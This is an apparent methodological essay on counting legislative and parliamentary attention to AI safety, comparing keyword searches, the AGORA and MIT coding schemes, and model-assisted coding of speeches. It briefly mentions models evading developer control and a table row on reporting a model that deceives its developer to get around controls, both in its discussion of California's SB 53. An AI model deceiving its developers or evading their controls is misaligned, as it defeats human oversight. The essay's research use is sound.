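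Adler criticizes the count's precision because many of the counted bills don't belong in it. Stanford HAI cautions about recall, since the count misses relevant laws that use other words. The same list can have both problems. The main mistake is to present a list built to catch anything that touches AI as a count of AI regulation.

Even a perfect count of AI bills would be a poor measure of attention to AI safety. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) found that the main themes of that year's bills were deepfakes, government use of AI, intimate images made without consent, and automated decisions. Under the working definitions, most of those bills would count as AI ethics or general technology policy.

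### Why "safety" is a poor search term

Adding "safety" to the search would not reliably isolate AI safety, because legislators constantly use the word when discussing roads, food, products and children online. In December 2025 the White House issued an executive order against state AI laws that, according to Stanford HAI, preserved the states' authority over child safety. A search for "artificial intelligence" and "safety" would probably match that order because of child safety, not AI safety.

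These false matches also become more common as people talk more about AI. Suppose 5% of speeches in a parliament mention AI, 10% use "safety" in connection with roads, food or children, and the two occur independently. Then 0.5% of speeches will contain both terms by coincidence. If AI later comes up in 20% of speeches, the coincidental matches rise to 2%, so the "AI safety" series quadruples even if no one has discussed AI safety.

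Many people also raise safety concerns without using the word "safety". Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects the right to use computers and AI tools, but it also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have risk policies that let humans override the system. A search for "AI safety" could easily miss the act, or a speech about a model that helps terrorists make a virus.

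*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted terms in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" 7 times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", only 7 used the word "ethics" in the text. Wilfley et al. reasonably take this as evidence that OpenAI avoids the vocabulary of ethics. It would be weaker evidence that OpenAI ignores ethical subjects, because an article on biased outputs need not contain the word "ethics".

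The term "policy" in the table is also misleading. In reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. OpenAI published a lot of this research in 2017, so the drop from 143 uses of the word that year to 10 in 2020 probably does not mean that the company lost interest in government.

### When official names change

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both changes disrupt any count that relies on the phrase "AI safety", because many of the matches come from official names.

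Suppose 40 speeches a year in the House of Commons name the British institute, and 10 others use the phrase "AI safety" for other reasons. A search for the phrase finds 50 speeches in 2024. If members talk about the same things in 2026 but use the institute's new name, the same search finds 10. The apparent 80% drop in attention is entirely due to the renaming. Governments change names at different times, so renaming also distorts comparisons between countries.

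An analyst can reduce the problem by searching for the old and new names together and by publishing a second series that excludes mentions of the institutes. Combining the names assumes that the institute kept doing much the same work. If its remit changed along with its name, some of the fall in the count may reflect a real fall in attention, and the analyst has to read speeches from before and after the change to find out.

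An organisation's own labels can shift in the same way. Wilfley and colleagues found that OpenAI first tagged its 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" as "Safety & Alignment" and later only as "Safety". A count by tag would therefore depend on when the researcher collected the pages.

### A worked search

A researcher looking for AI safety in parliamentary speeches might begin with this string:

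`("artificial intelligence" OR "AI" OR "machine learning") AND ("safety" OR "loss of control" OR "catastrophic")`

A speech matches if it contains at least one term from each bracket. Here is how the string would handle some invented remarks:

| Remark | Match? | About AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI Safety Institute should test models before release." | Yes | Yes |
| "AI cameras will improve road safety." | Yes | No |
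| "Machine learning can predict catastrophic floods." | Yes | No |
| "The AI Security Institute should test models before release." | No | Yes |
| "A chatbot told my constituent's son how to hurt himself." | No | Yes |
| "These systems could soon act against our wishes, and we could not switch them off." | No | Yes |

Requiring "safety" to appear within five words of "AI" would remove some false matches in long speeches, but not the one about road cameras. It would also miss speakers who introduce AI in one sentence and describe the danger in the next. Adding "security" to the second bracket would recover the remark about the AI Security Institute, but it would also bring in speeches about AI and border security. Adding "chatbot" to the first bracket would not recover the remark about the constituent's son, because that remark contains no term from the second bracket. The last remark has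 no distinctive term, so no sensible list of words would find it.

News searches have the same problems and others. One agency story reprinted in twenty newspapers can count as twenty articles. Many articles also mention AI only in passing, so researchers coding the Swedish press dropped some of the articles they retrieved. The AI Index lists IBM's exit from facial recognition and the Vatican's AI ethics plan among the five biggest news topics on AI ethics in 2020. A search for "AI ethics" would probably find most stories about the Vatican's plan but miss many about IBM's exit.

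### What keyword counts do well

Keyword counts take little work, and other people can check them. Anyone can search the 50 state legislatures' websites for "artificial intelligence" and compare the result with Stanford's. The new G20 count would be much harder to repeat because it depends on a browser agent and a commercial model that may change. Its pipeline does, however, store the passages behind each decision.

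Keyword counts can also establish large changes in attention to AI as a whole. Stanford's count of state AI laws rose from 1 in 2016 to 49 in 2023 and 150 in 2025. Even if two-fifths of the 2025 laws had little to do with AI, as Adler estimates for bills, 90 would remain. The rise from 131 laws in 2024 to 150 in 2025 is much weaker evidence of a change in attention, since a modest change in how often lawmakers mention AI in passing could account for it.

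For AI safety, keywords are most useful as a first step that gathers candidates for people or models to classify. The Center for Tech Responsibility and ACLU (2026), for instance, began with 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, then used computational methods to compare their contents. The first search should be broad, like Silva's first screening of research papers, because later coding can't recover a speech the search missed. A researcher can estimate how many relevant speeches were missed by reading a random sample of those the search left out. If the search left out 50,000 speeches and 2 of 500 sampled are about AI safety, it probably missed around 200, though with only two cases the true number could be several times higher or lower.

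## Annotated collections of AI bills and laws

A keyword search can find candidate laws, but people still have to read them and record what each one does about AI. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection annotated this way. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and Purdue University launched it in July 2024 with 168 fully annotated documents, and CSET now says it has more than 1,000. Unlike CAP's codes, which classify an AI bill by policy area, AGORA's codes record which risks of AI the bill addresses, with a separate code for safety.

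A team at MIT has since used a language model to sort the same documents by a different list of risks. The two lists differ in what counts as safety, so a researcher can get very different totals from the same laws.

### Which documents AGORA includes

A document qualifies for AGORA if it "directly and substantively" addresses the development, deployment or use of AI. Arnold and colleagues admit that this takes judgment, so they give screeners rules of thumb. A bill doesn't qualify if it mentions AI only in passing or only in its "findings", the opening clauses in which Congress explains why it is acting. A law on self-driving cars or automated decisions can qualify even if it never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

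The word "directly" excludes most laws that predate modern machine learning, even if they apply to AI. For example, the collection excludes the Civil Rights Act of 1964 but includes a new regulation applying it to racially discriminatory AI. This keeps the collection to a manageable size, but it probably also understates how much the law addresses AI ethics, because old civil rights and privacy statutes already address some of the same issues.

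Leaving out findings makes sense for a database of what laws do, but it makes AGORA a worse measure of what worries legislators. Suppose a bill opens with two pages on AI systems escaping human control, and its only binding clause funds a study of AI in farming. AGORA would include the bill because of the study, but its codes would not reflect the two pages.

Screeners also split up what AGORA calls packages, which are large laws with a few AI provisions among unrelated material. The standard example is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that authorises American military spending. Each distinct AI portion becomes a separate document. This keeps AI provisions from disappearing inside big bills, but it gives defence a lot of weight. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, by the CSET team that runs the archive, counts 147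 documents from laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 111 came from defence authorisation acts and the remaining 36 from 19 other laws.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Proposal to Passage*, by contrast, lists a single federal AI law for 2023 to 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Much of the gap arises because the Forum counts whole laws instead of sections, though the periods also differ and the Forum is more selective about what it tracks.

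### How AGORA defines safety

AGORA has 77 codes in five groups. Risk factors are traits that make an AI system more likely to cause harm, such as bias or poor security. Harms are the consequences, such as injury or financial loss. The largest group, governance strategies, covers what a document does about AI, such as requiring evaluations. The other two groups cover incentives to comply, for example fines, and the sectors in which people use the AI. A document gets every code that applies, and in May 2024 the median document had eight.

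In the second part of its study of Congress, the Emerging Technology Observatory describes the safety code, a risk factor, as addressing an AI system's potential negative impact on human life, health, property or the environment. Reliability and security have separate codes. The reliability code covers whether a system performs normally under expected conditions over a given period, and the bias code covers undesirable biases in a system's outputs, including by race or gender.

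AGORA's team adapted its risk codes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, which also separates privacy and transparency from safety. There, privacy means practices that protect people's autonomy, identity and dignity, and transparency means how much information about a system is available to the people who interact with it.

AGORA separates safety from the main subjects of AI ethics, which CAP can't do. But it assigns its safety code by what gets damaged, whereas the working definition of AI safety depends on how the damage happens. One of the Observatory's examples of a safety provision is a review of ways to protect against AI-enabled biological attacks, which easily fits the working definition. Another covers efforts to ensure that military systems can operate autonomously without GPS, which is mostly about making a weapon or vehicle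 work. Both get the same code, as would a law on the brakes of self-driving lorries. Someone studying loss of control would have to read the documents coded as safety.

The code for evaluation is an even worse proxy for safety testing. One of the Observatory's examples is an order for the Coast Guard to regularly assess whether unmanned boats and satellite tracking could help its missions. This is general technology policy, but it would be counted as an evaluation provision just like a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities.

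In the 147 congressional documents, security was the most common risk factor, followed by reliability and then safety. The Observatory attributes security's lead to the defence acts. About twice as many documents addressed risk factors as addressed harms, and both were less common than provisions such as those for government studies and support for AI.

### Annotation, validation and the reliability test

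One annotator reads the whole document and decides whether each of the 77 codes applies, based only on operative text, meaning text with practical effect. A validator then reads the document and discusses any disagreements with the annotator. People swap between the two roles, and AGORA's leaders settle the disagreements they can't resolve. Only one person screens each document for inclusion, and no validator checks that decision.

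Annotators at first coded whole documents, which left users unsure which passage of a long law was the reason for its safety code. Annotators now usually code segment by segment, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*. They judge each segment on its own, without looking up terms that the law defines elsewhere. If one section defines "catastrophic risk" and six others impose duties concerning it, some of those six may not get the safety code. The document as a whole would still get it, so counts of documents are more reliable than counts of segments.

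A language model drafts the summaries but doesn't assign codes. Records go online as soon as they pass screening, so anyone downloading the data should filter out those that a validator hasn't finished.

To test reliability, Arnold and colleagues had two separate annotator-validator pairs code the same 21 documents, then compared the finished codes. This is a sensible design because it tests the product that users get, and the pairs didn't confer. Agreement, measured by AC1, which corrects for chance, averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.43 to 1 across individual codes. The study doesn't report a value for the safety code, so its agreement could be anywhere in that range.

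The numbers also look odd because AC1 is lower than the study's second measure, Guilford's G, which averages 91.4% and ranges from 71.4% to 100%. For a yes-or-no code, G is twice the percent agreement minus one, which amounts to setting chance agreement at one half. In AC1, chance agreement is one half or less, so AC1 should never be lower than G.

The figures fit if the one labelled G is actually percent agreement and the one labelled AC1 is actually G, since 2 × 0.914 − 1 ≈ 0.83 and 2 × 0.714 − 1 ≈ 0.43. If so, the true AC1 is somewhat higher than 0.83.

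Agreement looks high mainly because both pairs correctly left most of the 77 codes blank. On the same reading, the pairs disagreed on 8.6% of the codes, or between six and seven per document, and the average AGORA document had only about ten codes at the time. If the 21 documents were typical, one pair left out about a third of the codes that the other assigned.

AC1 also overstates agreement on rare codes, as it did with the rare speeches earlier. If each pair gave the safety code to three of the 21 documents, and only one document received it from both pairs, AC1 would still be 0.75.

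Twenty-one documents are also too few to measure agreement on any single code precisely. If two pairs agreed on 19 of them, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 97%. The sample predates the move to segments, so nobody outside the project knows how reliable the newer codes are.

Still, this kind of coding is hard. For *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two researchers checked whether a model had assigned the right AI harms to 60 Reddit posts. They agreed on 71.7% of the posts, with an AC1 of 0.645. AGORA's result is respectable by comparison, though laws are more carefully written than Reddit posts.

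### The MIT AI Governance Map

The MIT AI Risk Initiative built its taxonomy by combining earlier lists of AI risks. Its 24 subdomains are grouped into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, human-computer interaction, socioeconomic and environmental harm, and "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The AI Governance Map uses a language model to classify AGORA's documents under this taxonomy.

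*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) reported a pilot covering more than 950 documents. Before the pilot, according to CSET, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A test on six documents can rule out a very poor model, but it shows little about how well a model identifies rare subjects. In the federal documents discussed below, the model marked about one in 18 as covering AI systems that pursue their own goals. Six documents drawn at random from such a collection would usually include no example.

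An update in April 2026 extended the map to over 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). According to a newsletter summary by learnbydoingwithsteven (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026), the update also replaced a five-point scale with a three-point one that the team considered more reliable, and changed the prompts to make the model less overconfident. The coarser scale seems wise, because *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) found that a model's scores for AI safety documents differed from those of human experts by one to two points on a five-point scale, although the experts largely agreed among themselves.

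On the new scale, 1 means the document doesn't mention the risk. A 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and contains no specific measures against it, and a 3 means it contains clear measures, typically in a paragraph or more. Some provisions fall between 2 and 3, such as a single sentence banning the release of models that can design pathogens, which is short but specific.

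The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model behind its map tends to find coverage that isn't there when a document uses the language of governance. The worst case is subdomain 6.5, "governance failure", which is for the risk that regulation can't keep up with AI. The model often counts documents that merely set up a committee, which shouldn't qualify. The Initiative's earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, says the model handles this category too poorly for the category's high ranking to be reliable. Its *MIT AI Governance Map*, which uses the collection as of 23 March 2026, calls the results indicative and says a systematic validation study is still under way.

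False positives distort the counts most in small categories. If the model wrongly flagged only 2% of the federal documents that don't discuss misaligned goals, about 13 of the 38 it flagged for that subject would be errors.

Some disagreements with human coders come from the categories themselves. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) tested a different model-based classifier on risks that MIT's team had sorted by hand. One was the risk of an ideal system being used for a purpose its creators didn't intend. The model classified it as malicious use, while MIT's coders had put it under AI system safety, and either choice seems defensible.

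### What goes into a "safety" total

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides the numbers to test whether adding up the six subdomains of MIT's seventh domain, which has "safety" in its name, measures attention to AI safety. The paper uses the map's scores for 684 US federal documents, both proposed and enacted, whose latest major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

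| Subdomain | Documents mentioning it | Documents scoring 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | 38 (5.6%) | 10 |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 123 (18.0%) | 40 |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38.2%) | 71 |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 (23.8%) | 72 |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | 9 (1.3%) | 1 |

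Of the 594 mentions, 424 are of robustness and transparency, and 161 are of misaligned goals and dangerous capabilities, the subjects most people who worry about advanced AI have in mind.

These mentions can't simply be turned into a number of documents, because one document may mention several subdomains. But they do set limits:

| What counts as safety | Fewest documents possible | Most documents possible |
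|---|---|---|
| 7.1 only | 38 (6%) | 38 (6%) |
| 7.1 and 7.2 | 123 (18%) | 161 (24%) |
| 7.1 to 7.3 | 261 (38%) | 422 (62%) |
| 7.1 to 7.4 | 261 (38%) | 585 (86%) |
| All of domain 7 | 261 (38%) | 594 (87%) |

From 6% to well over a third of federal AI documents concern "AI safety", depending on which subdomains the analyst includes. Anyone with the scores for each document can calculate the exact totals, and a careful study would publish several.

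The working definition of AI safety includes 7.1, 7.2 and the part of 7.3 in which failures hurt people, so it doesn't match any single row. Transparency belongs partly to ethics and partly to safety, depending on its purpose. AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems might deserve protection, belongs to neither, but no federal document mentions it, so it doesn't affect the total yet.

Some AI safety topics also fall outside domain 7. Subdomain 4.3 covers the use of AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and 112 documents mention it. A law about chatbots that encourage self-harm might go under 1.2 (exposure to toxic content) or 5.1 (overreliance and unsafe use).

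The appendix to Hung and colleagues' study swaps the definitions of 4.2 (fraud and scams) and 4.3 (weapons and cyberattacks). The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives them correctly. The swap is probably just an error in the table, but if it also affected the scoring, the number for weapons and cyberattacks might be 160 instead of 112.

The ranking of all 24 subdomains raises the same problem. In the federal documents, the model found these most often:

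- security vulnerabilities in AI systems (332 documents)
- governance failure (267)
- lack of robustness (261)
- competitive dynamics, meaning races between developers or countries (251)
- compromise of privacy (184)

AI welfare was the rarest, followed by multi-agent risks (9), the devaluation of human effort (16) and the concentration of power (21). The ranking for the full collection is similar, except that transparency replaces competitive dynamics in the top five.

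The conclusion on MIT's earlier page that legislators were willing to devote attention and resources to "model safety" is true only if model safety means secure and dependable software. Misaligned goals appear in 38 documents, tied with environmental harm and toxic content near the bottom of the list. Only 10 of those 38 documents describe clear measures to address them.

### California's frontier law under both schemes

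California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is a good test because hardly anyone would dispute that it is an AI safety law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the developers' main duties, which are to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents. The law defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

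The table applies the published definitions of both schemes to the law's main parts. This requires interpretation, so the results may differ from the codes either project has assigned.

| Part of the law | AGORA | MIT taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a model could help make weapons of mass destruction | Safety; harm to physical health or safety; evaluation | 7.2 dangerous capabilities; 4.3 weapons and mass harm |
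| Reporting a model that deceives its developer to get around controls | Safety | 7.1 misaligned goals |
| Protecting unreleased models from theft | Security | 2.2 security vulnerabilities |
| Publishing safety frameworks and reports | Disclosure; probably transparency | None, or 7.4 transparency |
| Fines for violations | Incentives for compliance | None |
| Planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Government support or convening | None, or 6.1 concentration of power |

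AGORA gives a fuller picture of how SB 53 works, including its fines and reporting duties. But AGORA's safety code would put SB 53 in the same category as a law on self-driving lorries. MIT's taxonomy would separate them, since the lorry law would go under 7.3 and SB 53 mainly under 7.1 and 7.2.

The two schemes also define transparency differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53 as a law to increase transparency among AI companies, which fits the broad sense used in AGORA's parent framework. MIT's subdomain 7.4 covers people being unable to understand how an AI system reaches its decisions, and a company can publish a long safety framework without making its model easier to understand. A strict coder would therefore score SB 53 as 1 on 7.4. A language model that tends to overstate coverage could easily give it a 3 because the law's title includes "transparency".

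Digital Policy Alert, a tracker whose staff now help count laws for Stanford's AI Index, classifies SB 53 differently again. Its entry, *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*, lists only one concern, "Discrimination & Bias". That fits poorly with the law's requirements, which, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, include testing for dangerous capabilities, reporting severe incidents and protecting whistleblowers. None of these is mainly about discrimination, so anyone who used that field to compare safety with ethics would count a prominent AI safety law as an ethics law.

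The Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA record, *California SB 53 September 2025*, marks the law as an editors' pick but carries a note that its summary is awaiting validation, so important laws aren't necessarily checked sooner.

It would make sense to use both schemes to count AI safety laws. An analyst could take every document that has AGORA's safety code or scores at least 2 on MIT's subdomains 7.1, 7.2 or 4.3, and then read the results. The human codes would catch some documents that the model missed, and the MIT subdomains would help to separate SB 53 from documents about lorries.

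### What a mostly federal collection can show

AGORA aims to include every federal AI bill and enacted law since 2020, so it is well suited to questions about Congress, such as whether dangerous capabilities appear in a growing share of AI bills. Its team adds state laws and foreign documents as it comes across them. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the online tool warns against drawing broad conclusions about China or Britain from the few documents AGORA has from each. Researchers can still apply AGORA's codes to their own documents. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) applied a modified version of them line by line to a separate set of texts.

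Most of the collection isn't law in force. Of the documents that the map classes as binding law, 44% are enacted, 43% are defunct and 12% are still proposed, according to the newsletter summary. Failed bills are still useful for measuring attention because they show what their sponsors cared about, but it would be a bad mistake to describe the same numbers as the amount of AI safety regulation in the United States.

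AGORA contains only documents about AI, so analysts can use it to measure what share of AI lawmaking concerns safety, but not what share of Congress's work does. If Congress wrote twice as many AI bills next year and the number on dangerous capabilities rose by half, the subject's share of AGORA would fall even though Congress was paying it more attention. Analysts can avoid this problem by dividing the number of bills on dangerous capabilities by the number of bills introduced on all subjects.

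AGORA's exclusion of general laws can also make a well-regulated subject look neglected. Hung and colleagues compared the federal documents with the views of 272 experts on which sectors are most vulnerable to AI risks. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks, yet finance appeared in fewer than 30% of the documents on any risk domain. This may reflect a real gap, but as the study acknowledges, AGORA leaves out the many existing banking rules that apply to AI without mentioning it.

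Every document in that comparison also counts equally, so a narrow section on weather research weighs as much as a major executive order. The results can also change greatly depending on which documents are included. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scores AI policies and company commitments on how far they address a list of risks, with the top score going to provisions backed by enforcement. Only 2% of the scores are top scores, and nearly all of those come from two European Union laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. In a collection of mostly American federal bills, those two laws would barely affect the totals.

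## Coding speeches in parliamentary debates

In speeches, legislators often raise worries about AI that never appear in the operative text of a bill, which is the only part AGORA codes. Parliaments produce millions of speeches, so researchers now use software for most of the coding and have people check it.

### Software that assigns CAP topics

The CAP Babel Machine, an open-source system from Miklós Sebők and colleagues, sorts texts into CAP's 21 major topics. Its models were trained on 2.66 million hand-coded items in nine languages, drawn from ten kinds of sources, including laws, budgets, news and speeches. Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues (2026) report in *Supercharging Agenda Setting Research* that the system's F1 scores range from 0.62 to 0.96, depending on the language and kind of text.

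They expected a model trained only on debates to do better on debates, so they built ParlaCAP, a dataset of over 8 million speeches from 28 European national and regional parliaments, each with a topic label. They made it in four steps:

1. They drew 1,200 speeches from each of 29 parliaments' transcripts, or 34,800 in all.
2. GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024, gave each speech one of the 21 topics or "Other", which covers greetings, points of order and personal stories. This cost about $100.
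3. They trained a much smaller model, which had already processed 1.72 billion words of parliamentary proceedings, to reproduce GPT-4o's labels.
4. The smaller model labelled the full dataset. Where its confidence in a topic was below 0.60, the speech got the label "Mix" instead.

The small model is far cheaper to run on millions of speeches, and people need to label only enough speeches to test the results. Three people coded about 400 Croatian speeches to check GPT-4o's labels. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.59 to 0.68 between pairs of coders, and from 0.60 to 0.64 between GPT-4o and each coder. So GPT-4o agreed with the coders about as well as they agreed with each other, though this agreement is not very high given that CAP has decades of rules and examples for its topics. A newer model might follow the instructions better, but it would be hard to show this while the human coders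 disagree so often.

One of the three then labelled test speeches in four languages. Each score below is the mean of the F1 scores for all labels, so a rare topic counts as much as a common one.

| Test speeches | Best Babel Machine model | ParlaCAP | ParlaCAP without "Mix" speeches |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Croatian | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Serbian | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
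| Bosnian | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues credit ParlaCAP's lead mainly to its training on the same kind of text. The test's design may also explain some of the lead. They used GPT-4o's labels to choose the speeches, and the annotators followed the same topic descriptions as GPT-4o, while the Babel Machine was trained on labels from national teams that followed their own rules. Three of the four test languages are very closely related, so the scores may not hold for Greek or Turkish.

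### Where speeches about AI end up

ParlaCAP uses CAP's categories, which don't include AI, so its users can't look up speeches on AI by label. It assigns only major topics, which are coarser than subtopics such as 1709, so a speech about testing AI models would probably get the same label as speeches about television. Most of the training speeches date from 2015 to mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released.

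Another possible problem is that ParlaCAP's comparisons of parliaments exclude speeches labelled "Mix", which made up 9% of the English test speeches and 11% of the others. A speech that covers AI's effects on jobs, privacy and defence could easily get this label, so the exclusion may well remove AI speeches more often than speeches about, say, pensions.

General topics are more useful once a researcher has found the AI speeches. *FrameASt* (Klamm, Rehbein and Ponzetto, 2022) proposes using CAP topics to record how different parties discuss the same agenda item. Its example is COVID-19, which a speaker can treat as a matter of health, civil rights or the economy.

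Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence as a Policy Problem*, did much the same for AI in the German Bundestag. They hand-coded 2,081 statements by CAP topic, drawn from 356 speeches between November 2017 and November 2019. Every party strongly connected AI with technology and domestic commerce. Beyond that, the parties mostly linked AI to their usual subjects: the Greens to the environment and transport, the far-right AfD to law and crime, and the Left to civil rights and social welfare.

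The main finding here is that AI is scattered across issue codes, which also makes AI bills hard to count. But a statement about machines escaping human control would still go under technology, along with calls for research funding. The researchers also can't report how reliable their codes are, because the second coder checked the first coder's work instead of coding independently.

Lemke and colleagues also ran a dictionary search of the same speeches for words associated with each CAP topic, and the results differed from those of the hand coding. By this method, members of the Bundestag talked about AI mainly in terms of government operations and international cooperation, followed by civil rights, labour and education. One likely reason is that parliamentarians mention ministries and other countries in speeches on almost any subject. The hand coding seems more trustworthy, since a reader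 can tell when a ministry is mentioned only in passing.

### Finding a rare topic

Any AI safety code would have to cope with a lack of examples. ParlaCAP had this problem with Public Lands, CAP's topic for national parks, forest fires and grazing. Only 145 of its 34,800 labeled speeches were coded as Public Lands, and its first model scored an F1 of just 0.30 on the topic. To find more examples, ParlaCAP searched English machine translations of all the parliaments' speeches for keywords such as "national park". GPT-4o then labeled up to 2,000 random matches for each keyword, which produced another 779 Public Lands speeches. With 924 examples, F1 rose to 0.80.

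The same method could work for AI safety, which is probably even rarer. If one speech in 1,000 concerned it, a random sample of 34,800 would contain about 35 examples. A keyword search could find hundreds more with little effort, but the model would be trained mostly on speeches that use the expected words. It might reliably detect speeches that mention "loss of control" but often miss ones like a member's story about a chatbot and a constituent's son.

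An F1 of 0.80 is also less impressive than it sounds. It probably comes from the test sets, because raising one label out of 22 by 0.50 would lift the average by about 0.02, which is roughly how much the averages rose. Those test sets contain similar numbers of speeches on every topic, and real debates don't. Suppose a model finds 80% of the speeches on a topic and wrongly flags 1% of all other speeches:

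| Where the model is used | Speeches | On the topic | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | 22,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 210 | 79% |
| All debates | 100,000 | 100 | 80 | 999 | 7% |
| Only speeches that mention AI | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 9 | 90% |

The model performs equally well in all three rows, but in the full debates it would label more than ten times as many speeches as AI safety speeches as there really are. Searching for AI terms first and classifying only the matches removes nearly all of these errors.

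### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, used this two-stage design in the largest coded study of AI debates so far. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, covering January 2023 to April 2026. Using multilingual word lists for AI, automation and related technologies, they selected 19,411 candidates. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then classified each candidate by whether it connected the technology to work, which left 5,317 speeches. Of these, 3,076 made the connection directly, for example by discussing wages or workplace monitoring, and the rest made it more loosely, for example through productivity.

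Gemini also recorded how each speaker described AI's effect on work (as a threat, an opportunity or both) and up to two responses the speaker favoured. The options were regulation and restriction, enablement and investment, training, and compensation. A speech that warned of job losses but promised retraining and subsidies for AI companies would be coded as threat, training and enablement. Gemini was not given the speaker's party, which could otherwise have biased it towards coding a socialist's speech as threat.

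Radical-left speakers described AI as a threat in about nine in ten speeches with a clear diagnosis, compared with around a third of such speeches by liberals, conservatives and the radical right. Enablement and investment made up 55.2% of all responses, and compensation only 2.3%.

The validation is much better than most. On 538 speeches coded by the lead human coder, Gemini's decisions about relevance had a kappa of 0.947, with precision of 96.9% and recall of 95.7%. A second person coded 190 speeches that the team chose for their difficulty, and kappa fell to 0.679. The coding of threats and opportunities was still good on these harder speeches, with an F1 of 0.891.

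The first kappa is far above ParlaCAP's alphas, partly because a yes-or-no question is easier than a choice among 22 labels and partly because relevant speeches were fairly common. A kappa of 0.947 with 97.8% agreement implies that about 29% of the 538 speeches were relevant, close to the 27% among all the candidates. Safety speeches would probably be a smaller share of the candidates, so the same number of mistakes would lower kappa more. The recall figure covers only Gemini's part of the work, so it doesn't account for speeches that the word lists missed.

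These figures are shares of all speeches, unlike the AI Index's old counts of sessions that mentioned AI, which lacked a proper denominator. Candidates rose from 1.06% of speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of candidates that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore rose from about 0.19% of all speeches to 0.57%, while the remaining candidates rose from 0.87% to 1.13%. Work accounts for about 60% of the overall increase. Apart from speeches that cover both work and safety, safety can account for at most the other 40%, which also includes speeches on deepfakes, defence, schools and other topics.

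Chueri and Törnberg have no safety category, and their existing codes can't substitute for one. When they grouped the speeches coded "regulation and restriction" by subject, the largest group (36.1%) was about copyright, the creative industries and the media. Among threats, 53.1% of the content was about lost jobs and income. These groupings are exploratory, and the team didn't validate them as it did the main codes. Even so, using the regulation code to measure concern about dangerous AI would mostly count speeches about other subjects.

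A speech can also enter or leave the dataset for reasons unrelated to safety. If a member calls for a ban on superintelligence because it could kill everyone, the speech is a candidate, but Gemini should discard it because it isn't about work. If the member adds that superintelligence would take everyone's job first, the speech should count as a threat with a regulatory response. Senator Bernie Sanders makes both kinds of argument. In October 2025 he released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs. In September 2026 he announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The dataset ends before that announcement and excludes Sanders' speeches anyway because it covers only lower houses.

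### Few studies code safety in debates

Nobody appears to have published a count of parliamentary speeches about AI safety, existential risk or loss of control with a measure of coder agreement. Several similar studies use broader categories or don't count speeches.

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares debates in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland from 2014 to 2024. Talk of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT, and the paper attributes most of the surge to concerns about ethics and regulation. American speakers emphasised defence, while those in Singapore linked AI to innovation and the workforce. The speeches about ethics and regulation could easily include many about AI safety, such as calls for mandatory testing of dangerous models, but the headline results don't report safety separately. *Framing contestation and public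 influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) similarly treats economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as the most prominent in American AI policy.

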